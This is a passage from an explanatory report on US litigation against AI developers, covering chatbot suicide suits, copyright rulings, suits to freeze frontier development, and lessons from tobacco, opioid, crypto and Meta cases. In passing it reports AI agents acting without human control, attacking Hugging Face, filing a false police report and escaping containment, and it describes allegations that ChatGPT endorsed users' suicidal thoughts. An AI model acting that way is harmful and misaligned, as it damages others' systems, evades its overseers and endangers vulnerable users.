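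4. Either side can ask the judge to decide the case without a trial if the important facts aren't in dispute.
5. Otherwise a jury or judge hears the evidence and decides, and the loser can appeal.

Most suits settle before trial, so a company often changes its conduct without any court having ruled against it.

Discovery can affect a company's operations before any court finds that it broke the law. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI had to do so until late September. Discovery can also reveal information that outsiders might not otherwise learn. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public the sworn testimony of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about why he had wanted the board to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

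Legal costs threaten small companies more than large ones. ROSS Intelligence, a legal-search start-up, closed in January 2021, eight months after Thomson Reuters sued it, and blamed the expense of the suit. OpenAI and Google can pay lawyers for years, so bad publicity probably worries them more than legal costs. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites research finding that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they might lose. Several complaints against OpenAI make an allegation that could hurt its reputation in this way. They allege that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before Google's Gemini.

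If the plaintiff wins, the court can award damages for the harm, add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, or issue an injunction. An appeals court's ruling binds lower courts in later cases, while a settlement binds only the parties, who can keep its terms secret.

Litigation also gives developers a reason not to look for problems. If a researcher documents a dangerous flaw, a plaintiff can later use that record to prove the company knew. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially worrying for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover and disclose new risks. He concludes that lawsuits can't replace rules that apply before harm occurs.

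### Negligence and product liability

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused their injury. Following the industry's usual practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932, an appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not having working radios, even though most tugs didn't have them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force because a court can use them to decide what reasonable care requires.

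Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the plaintiff may not have to prove carelessness. One test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies this as an argument in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's death. Another test is whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, as in Florida's suit against OpenAI.

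But product liability applies only to products, and no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan. Product liability also mostly covers things a company has sold or distributed. If a developer's model causes harm during internal use, or thieves steal its weights, a plaintiff would probably have to rely on negligence.

Negligence law also has a gap, because companies usually have no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may nearly fall into both gaps, because OpenAI hadn't sold the agents to anyone and a judge might treat the cost of cleaning up after a hack as purely financial. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to AI behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour itself,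 so that a family suing because a chatbot encouraged their child to commit suicide wouldn't need an expert on how OpenAI tests its models.

### Why causation is hard to prove

The plaintiff has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the company's conduct, and that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognise. Both are difficult to show in suicide cases, because a person in crisis often has several problems and courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, though with many exceptions. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had told their son to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years earlier.

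Statistics don't necessarily solve this. Suppose that 2 in every 100,000 people of a certain kind would suffer some injury in a year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 3. The chance that the chatbot caused any one user's injury is then:

(3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 33 percent

A civil plaintiff normally has to show a more than 50 percent probability that the defendant caused the injury. If the only evidence were statistics showing that a chatbot had caused a third of its users' injuries, every injured user would lose, including those it had harmed. Statistics alone would be enough only if the product more than doubled the risk of injury.

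People who sue over harm from a chatbot have an advantage in proving causation, because the conversations are often saved and a jury can read what the model told the user shortly before the harm. Such evidence would be much harder to find after a biological attack. The attacker might have used several models, run one of them privately and also read textbooks, and each developer could argue that its own model made no difference.

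### Garcia and the question of what a product is

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued the app's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

In May 2025, seven months after the filing, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the claims for wrongful death and deceptive practices survived, while the judge dismissed one for intentionally causing emotional distress. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the judge held the app to be a product for claims about defects in its design rather than about the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, but a character's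 romantic messages to a child are harder to classify, because they express ideas and also result from the company's design decisions.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that a defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal. The companies settled this case and four related ones in January 2026, about 15 months after Garcia filed, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges are free to disagree with it. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that early wins like this might be "false hope" for plaintiffs.

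### Raine and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Other families followed, and on 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the cases to proceed together as No. 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13.

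Coordination lets one judge manage discovery and common legal questions for suits from several counties. It can delay cases at the start but save time later, and Murphy paused these cases until a trial judge took over. All of them concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the families. None appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines filed. In October the same lawyers brought four more suits, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the lawyers expect these to join the proceeding.

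Many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people who died, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, among the eight cases that the coordination motion discussed. Parental controls wouldn't have protected the three adults. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

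### Which product changes followed the suits?

| Change | Earlier suit | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds suicide-prevention pop-ups and a stricter model for minors, October 2024 | Garcia, filed about the same day | Press coverage of the death |
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT, September 2025 | Raine, a month earlier | A Senate hearing and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry |
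| Character.AI bans under-18s from open-ended chats, November 2025 | Garcia, 13 months earlier, and several others | The same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Raine and seven suits filed in November 2025 | Newer models had replaced it for nearly all users |

The evidence is strongest for *Raine*. On the day the family sued, OpenAI published its plans for parental controls and better handling of users in crisis. It said it had meant to wait until after its next major update, but that recent cases had persuaded it to share more right away. The suit therefore probably brought the announcement forward, but it may not have been the reason for the plans, since OpenAI could hardly have worked them out that same day.

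The suits also had effects through institutions other than the courts. In September 2025 Garcia testified before the Senate and included papers from her court case as exhibits in her written testimony (Garcia, 2025). A few hours before the hearing, Altman announced that OpenAI would try to estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT told teenagers.

These changes mostly concern who can use a chatbot and how it responds to someone in distress. OpenAI did retrain its main model in October 2025 to respond better to signs of psychosis and suicidal thinking, so litigation may have had a small effect on frontier training. None of the changes dealt with hacking, biological weapons or control of AI agents.

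### What copyright suits changed

Copyright plaintiffs can prove causation more easily, since a company either copied a book or didn't. The main dispute is over fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges look mostly at whether the copier used the work for a new purpose and whether the copying hurt the market for the original.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Their *First Amended Complaint*, by the law firm Lieff Cabraser, argued that the company would have had no commercial product without books like theirs. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not.

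This left Anthropic facing a trial over how it had obtained the books. If the copying was wilful, the law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, or between about $360 million and $72 billion for the roughly 482,000 works in the case. In September 2025, a little over a year after the authors sued, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work. It also had to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

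Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a suit that authors had filed almost two years earlier. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Meta won because the authors hadn't presented evidence of this. The two judges reached similar results for conflicting reasons, and authors who sue later will know what evidence Chhabria wants.

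The ROSS case took far longer. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020 over ROSS's use of summaries from Westlaw, its legal database, to train a competing search tool. The Third Circuit ruled on 29 September 2026 that this was not fair use. By then, ROSS had been out of business for over five years. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether developers can train chatbots on copyrighted work (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

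Together the rulings give developers a strong reason to buy or license books instead of downloading pirated copies. But the suits didn't start this change. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books in early 2024, months before the authors sued, and OpenAI signed its first licence with a news agency in July 2023, five months before The New York Times' suit. The settlement also made Anthropic pay for past piracy, an amount equal to about 11 percent of its annualized revenue in February 2026.

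Other developers may have to pay too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* reports that authors who rejected their share of the Anthropic settlement have sued six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reports a second such suit. But a developer that pays for its books can still train a model with the same capabilities.

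### Suits to stop development

A few plaintiffs have asked courts to restrict frontier AI development or the companies behind it. Tam Hunt, a Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate, sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI adopted safety measures the company itself had called for, as he wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2025, less than nine months after Hunt filed it. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge found that Hunt's expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal injury to sue over, but allowed him to amend most of his claims.

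In a federal suit filed in August 2024, Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. In March 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because Musk hadn't shown that he was likely to win. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A win for Musk would mainly have changed who controlled OpenAI and its money, and the company could have kept training models.

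In the broadest suit, filed on 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including the Hugging Face attack and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also relies on the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

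No court appears to have ruled on the request by early December, but a similar request from a state may already have had some effect. In September, Florida asked the judge in its lawsuit to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. This is the closest litigation has come to affecting frontier training. However, OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and might have paused anyway. Without a court order, it could also decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

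### What a judge would have to find

The nonprofits first need standing, which means an injury of their own. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that this is hard when a risk is spread across everyone. Under California's unfair-competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to respond to AI's dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the US Supreme Court rejected one in a federal case the next year. This difference is probably why the nonprofits sued in state court.

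They must then show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. The complaint objects to five practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- trying to build AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
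- deploying models that their developers could lose control of

Hacking is the easiest of these to connect to existing law. California has no statute against building AGI, and the companies can argue that the legislature chose disclosure over a ban when it passed SB 53. That defence is incomplete because, under a 1999 precedent, a statute protects a practice only if it permits the practice, not if it merely fails to prohibit it. But California judges can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complicated economic policy.

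The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, as California did in its own suit four days later. Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* defends using nuisance law against broad social problems, but a reply in the same journal, *The New Public Nuisance* (2023), objects that this bypasses democratic accountability. The objection has some force here, since one judge in San Francisco would decide how fast the American AI industry can move. But the California legislature or Congress could overrule that judge's reading of state law.

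A judge would also have to find that future harm is likely enough to justify an order. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, written by a non-lawyer, says American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people. The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs, because a company can't easily call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has estimated its probability. But a 25 percent chance that AI goes badly for the world doesn't show that Anthropic's next model will cause that harm.

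Legal scholars disagree about whether building a frontier model can itself be negligent. Gabriel Weil argues that under negligence law, courts ask only whether a company took reasonable precautions, so the law can't deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find an activity too dangerous to carry on at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. Their dispute is about damages, but a judge who agreed with Ramakrishnan would find it easier to call frontier development unreasonable.

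If the nonprofits want an order before trial, the judge has to consider how likely they are to win and compare the harm each side could suffer in the meantime. California also generally requires the plaintiff to put up security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so security for even a small fraction of the cost of a freeze could be more than four nonprofits can raise.

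A narrower order seems much more likely. For example, a judge could require a company to test its agents on computers without internet access and to let an outside expert check them. Such an order would address harm that has already happened and would be much easier to define and enforce than a ban on "the most advanced" models.

### The antitrust suit against a slowdown

Unlike the nonprofits, which want AI companies to stop, another group of plaintiffs is suing because the companies might slow down. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, citing their leaders' public support for a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Their theory is presumably that a slowdown would give customers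 worse products for their money.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. Subscribers who sue AI companies under the act have to prove that the companies actually made an agreement. Similar public statements by several chief executives aren't enough, since each might have reached that view independently. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing better models.

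A real agreement among AI companies to slow down would carry much more legal risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept the danger of competition itself as a defence. Courts might also reject this defence from AI companies that agreed to delay their models, however sincere their concern about safety.

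Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Eleven days after the suit began, all four companies still signed the White House accord and agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. But sharing test methods is easier to defend than agreeing on a pause, and a company's lawyers may now object to even discussing a pause. A court order against all the developers would mostly avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying a judge rather than making a deal with its competitors.

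## What happened when tobacco, opioids and crypto were governed through lawsuits and enforcement?

Most suits against frontier developers are too new to show how they will end. Earlier campaigns against cigarette makers, opioid sellers, crypto companies and Meta give a better idea of what suits and penalties achieve and how long they take. Critics call this approach regulation by enforcement, which means making an industry's rules case by case instead of publishing them in advance. Companies then learn what the law requires from a complaint, a judgment or a competitor's settlement.

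### Tobacco

Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against American cigarette companies. Only two succeeded, and appeals courts reversed both verdicts. The companies could argue that smokers had chosen to take the risk.

State attorneys general avoided that argument by suing over the states' own costs. In May 1994 Mississippi sued the tobacco companies for what it had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The companies couldn't blame the illnesses on the plaintiff's choice to smoke, because the plaintiff was the state. Forty states had sued by the summer of 1997, according to Hering's *Tobacco* (2018), a chapter in a handbook for attorneys general.

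That June the companies offered $368 billion over 25 years. The deal needed an act of Congress because it would have protected them from some future suits, and Congress rejected it. Instead, 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies in November 1998, 54 months after Mississippi sued. The companies promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years and further yearly payments for as long as they sell cigarettes. They also agreed to stop using cartoons and billboards, close three industry bodies, publish their internal documents and stop opposing state laws meant to keep tobacco from young people.

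The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had meanwhile tried to regulate cigarettes under a 1938 law on drugs and medical devices. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never given the FDA that power. The major questions doctrine grew partly out of this decision. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 15 years after Mississippi's suit.

The settlement's marketing limits avoided this problem because the companies had agreed to them by contract. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts' limits on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly on First Amendment grounds, but the settlement's billboard ban stayed in force.

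Adult smoking fell faster after the 1998 settlement. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* gives national rates of 25.5 percent in 1990, 24.1 percent in 1998 and 20.9 percent in 2005. That is a decline of about 0.2 percentage points a year before the settlement and 0.5 afterwards. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019.

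The settlement probably explains only part of the decline in smoking. It worked partly by making cigarettes more expensive, but taxes later raised prices much more. In Minnesota, which had settled separately, the price of a pack rose by 76 cents in 1999, and state and federal taxes then added $3.87, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* reports that the settlement both helped other tobacco policies pass and coincided with them, which makes its own effect hard to isolate.

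The settlement also needed legislation to work. Companies that hadn't signed could advertise freely and undercut those that had, so the settling states passed laws making these companies set money aside for every cigarette they sold. Some used a loophole to get most of it back, and others were abroad and hard to sue, so the states had to pass more laws.

### Opioids

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996 and played down the risk of addiction. West Virginia sued in 2001 and settled three years later for $10 million. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients and agreed to pay about $600 million. Neither penalty did much to slow OxyContin sales, which kept growing until about 2010.

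Cities, counties and states began a much larger wave of suits in 2014, and more than 3,000 governments eventually sued opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. Many used the legal theory of public nuisance, which California now uses against OpenAI. They argued that the companies had flooded communities with pills and should pay to repair the damage, as a polluter would. Under this theory, they did not have to prove which company's pills had killed which person.

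Courts disagreed about the nuisance theory. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment in November 2021, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of a lawful product like prescription opioids. Three months later, Johnson & Johnson and three distributors still completed a $26 billion settlement with most other states. A company facing thousands of plaintiffs has to win nearly every case, so even a doubtful legal theory can produce a large settlement. Later deals, mostly with pharmacies and other manufacturers, took the total above $50 billion.

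By the time Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company. The family offered up to $6 billion in return for protection from further suits. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024 because the Sacklers hadn't filed for bankruptcy themselves. A judge approved a $7.4 billion replacement plan in November 2025, 24 years after West Virginia sued Purdue.

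The opioid settlements changed conduct. Distributors must stop suspicious orders and share data on where pills go, and Johnson & Johnson agreed not to sell opioids, though it had already stopped. But nearly 645,000 Americans died of opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2021, before the main settlement took effect. By then, almost nine in ten opioid deaths involved synthetic opioids, mostly illegal fentanyl. Distributors' ordering systems would not catch illegal fentanyl, but the settlement money can still pay for treatment.

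### Crypto

In December 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Ripple for selling about $1.3 billion of a cryptocurrency called XRP without registering it as a security. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, an investment is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from others' work. In July 2023 a judge found that Ripple's direct sales to institutions had broken the law but its sales through public exchanges hadn't. She later fined Ripple $125 million, though the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

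Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, stopped trading XRP a few weeks after the Ripple suit and resumed on the day of the 2023 ruling. The SEC had sued Coinbase itself in June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, but the company kept operating. An agency that makes rules by choosing whom to sue can also miss the most dangerous company. The SEC hadn't sued FTX before that exchange collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

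Most of this campaign ended with a change of president. In February 2025, five weeks after Trump took office, the SEC dropped the Coinbase case and said its decision had nothing to do with the merits. It gave up its Ripple appeal that August and left the fine in place.

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, such as one dollar). Issuers must hold safe assets worth at least as much as the coins they have sold. The act didn't settle when a traded token counts as a security, which was the question in the Ripple and Coinbase cases.

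The crypto industry had also spent heavily on politics. Coinbase and Ripple were among the largest donors to a group that raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others launched a similar group for AI in August 2025, with more than $100 million.

### The fair-notice objection

Crypto companies complained that the SEC was punishing them for breaking rules it had refused to write. Coinbase had formally asked for rules in July 2022, 11 months before the SEC sued it. The SEC had allowed Coinbase to sell its shares to the public in 2021, when Coinbase was already running much the same business. The SEC replied that allowing a share sale doesn't mean approving the company's business.

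The complaint has a constitutional basis. Due process requires the government to give fair notice, so that a reasonable person can tell what the law forbids before being punished. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out penalties against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the broadcasts.

This argument did little to help the crypto companies in court. The judge in the Ripple case rejected it for the sales to institutions, and the judge in Coinbase's case thought the disputed transactions fitted comfortably within nearly 80 years of case law. Coinbase did better in a separate case. An appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the SEC hadn't properly explained its refusal to write rules, but didn't order it to write any.

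AI developers could make the same complaint about an order on how they contain or test their agents, since no federal rule specifies how secure a test environment must be. The closest precedent is probably the Federal Trade Commission's suit against the hotel company Wyndham for careless data security, after hackers had broken into its systems three times. Wyndham objected that the commission had never said what security it required. In 2015 an appeals court sided with the commission, reasoning that Wyndham should have seen the problem at least after the second attack. By this logic, a developer might plausibly claim surprise the first time its agents escape, but would struggle to do so after several similar incidents.

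The objection is even weaker against deception claims. A company that advertises constant monitoring has set its own standard, so it can't easily argue that nobody told it what was expected.

### Meta's settlement over teenagers

In October 2023, two years after newspapers reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, a group of states sued the company in federal court. They accused it of designing its apps to be addictive, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting children's data. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, just over a week into the trial and 34 months after the states sued.

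News reports put the total for Meta's settlement with the states at either $17 billion or $18 billion. PPC Land (2026) added up the payments in the court documents. The higher figure apparently includes a separate deal with Texas (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

| Part of the deal | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten payments to 51 states and territories | $11.66 billion | None |
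| Ten further payments | $5.02 billion | Meta's main rivals accept similar limits, and the largest also pay |
| Older privacy claims | $0.46 billion | None |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion | None |
| Texas | About $1 billion | Separate agreement |
| **Total** | **About $18.2 billion** | |

Meta therefore has to pay the 51 states and territories at least $12.19 billion. The main guaranteed payments come to about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Even so, the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls the agreement the largest state consumer-protection settlement outside tobacco.

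By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Meta also has to hide "like" counts from teenagers, silence most notifications during school hours and check users' ages by methods that meet numerical accuracy targets. Most of the changes are due by late February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether they help.

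The terms have large gaps. Time spent messaging or watching videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count towards the two hours. Teenagers also have to switch off autoplay and the personalised feed themselves. In *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, Shahid (2026) considers this a serious weakness and cites the head of Instagram's testimony that the company had struggled to get teenagers to use its "Take a Break" feature.

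Teenagers can also move to another app. Researchers interviewed for *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) said the deal would work only if those three companies joined. If they accept similar limits, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour per app and its night block will start at 10 p.m.

In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) objects to Meta rewarding states with an extra $5 billion for getting its competitors to accept its rules. She found no precedent for a company paying officials such a bounty. TikTok then settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it too.

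Keller thinks TikTok's promises are much weaker than Meta's. Meta's agreement requires any state that gives a competitor easier terms to ease Meta's terms to match, so Alabama, which signed both deals, could have to ease Meta's.

### Is this a good way to make rules?

The best argument for governing through lawsuits is that it has worked when Congress hasn't. The states reached their tobacco settlement months after Congress rejected a similar deal. A trial also puts a kind of pressure on a company that a legislative hearing doesn't. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said Meta's decision to settle showed that "the prospect of paying real money works", though he also gave some credit to a bill pending in California (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

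Lawsuits can also produce the evidence for later laws. The tobacco companies' internal papers are now in a public archive of more than 19 million documents. After Meta settled, supporters of online-safety bills treated the deal as a roadmap, and the bills' sponsors still wanted a statute, according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026).

Settlements can include terms that a legislature might not be able to impose. The National Association of Attorneys General counts this as an advantage of the tobacco agreement, whose terms aren't open to constitutional defences. Keller considers it dangerous. She argues that if a law limiting what teenagers can see online would violate the First Amendment, officials shouldn't get the same result through a private deal that the teenagers can't challenge.

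Settlement money can also give states a financial interest in sales of the product they are trying to restrict. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* explains that the tobacco companies' payments fall when their cigarette sales fall. States can spend the money on anything. A state that received a share of an AI company's revenue for 25 years might become less willing to slow that company down.

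The method is also slow. The tobacco settlement took 54 months from the first state suit, and the main opioid settlement took nearly eight years from the start of the 2014 wave of suits. Meta's settlement took 34 months, while California's SB 53 took about 12. Companies sometimes act before they settle. Meta launched restricted Instagram accounts for teenagers 11 months after the states sued, though critics, including former employees, have called its safety features window dressing.

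### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

The states succeeded against tobacco, opioid and social media companies partly because they could document harm, show what the companies knew, sue in large numbers and expect most of the defendants to be able to pay. The SEC lacked some of these advantages in its crypto cases. The judge in the Ripple case refused to order the company to give up its profits because the SEC hadn't shown that the institutional buyers lost money. The SEC was also the only plaintiff in each case, so one election was enough to end most of its campaign. Fifty separately chosen attorneys general are much less likely to drop their cases together.

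Harm from frontier AI is already documented in the suicide cases and the attack on Hugging Face, but there is no comparable evidence for catastrophic risk. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies 30 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, when it could cite an enormous number of deaths. Lawsuits that need this much evidence can't prevent the first disaster.

Tobacco companies hid their research, but AI developers publish test results and incident reports, and their executives discuss the dangers in interviews. These disclosures make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that a company knew about a risk, but harder to prove deception.

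At least eleven states are now suing OpenAI, and the number of plaintiffs is growing, but states have put much less pressure on other frontier developers.

Large developers can afford settlements like Meta's, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States about $16 trillion, roughly 900 times the most that Meta could owe the 51 states and territories. A developer that caused a pandemic would go bankrupt, as Purdue did, and its victims would wait years for a small share of their losses.

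Just as the tobacco settlement didn't bind cigarette companies that didn't sign it, a settlement with the main American frontier AI developers wouldn't bind Chinese companies or anyone who had downloaded an open model. States could pass laws against selling such models, as they did for cigarettes, but keeping files off the internet is much harder than keeping cigarettes out of shops.

AI models also change faster than cigarettes did. OpenAI retired GPT-4o before any of the coordinated California suits over it had reached a verdict, so an order about a particular model could easily come too late. An order about how a company tests its models, contains its agents or submits to audits would stay useful longer.

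Meta's settlement offers a model for the audits. The states and Meta choose the auditor jointly, and Meta pays. The auditor can see internal data, interview staff and take concerns to the attorneys general, and must publish a summary of each report. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must agree with the auditor on a plan to fix it. Under the White House accord, by contrast, auditors report to the company's board.

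## Do technical standards arrive sooner than laws?

If a court orders a frontier developer to contain its agents securely, an auditor needs a definition of secure containment to check the developer against. Engineers usually write such definitions into a technical standard, a published set of requirements that companies can choose to follow. Some AI standards have come out faster than most laws, but the European standards meant to support the EU AI Act came so late that the EU postponed part of the act.

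### How a standard is made

European AI standards go through these steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, to write a standard.
2. Experts appointed by those national bodies draft it in a joint committee called JTC 21.
3. In a public enquiry, the national bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it.
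4. The committee revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it is satisfied.

The last step gives a harmonised standard its legal effect. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers.

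The international bodies ISO and IEC also work through expert committees and national votes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes its own guidance. It takes public comments but doesn't need an outside vote.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A large customer can write a standard into its contracts. Visa and Mastercard, for example, require shops that accept their cards to follow a security standard the card companies wrote. A shop can refuse only if it stops taking cards.

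Customers can also ask for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them. An outside auditor checks the organisation and issues a certificate. Anthropic got one in January 2025. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work and gives little information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

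Courts can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care. A standard on isolating AI agents during tests would also weaken a developer's complaint that nobody had told it what was expected.

Legislators sometimes refer to standards directly. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how its safety framework takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. A 2025 Texas act gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI.

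### How long standards take

| Text | Start | Finish | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
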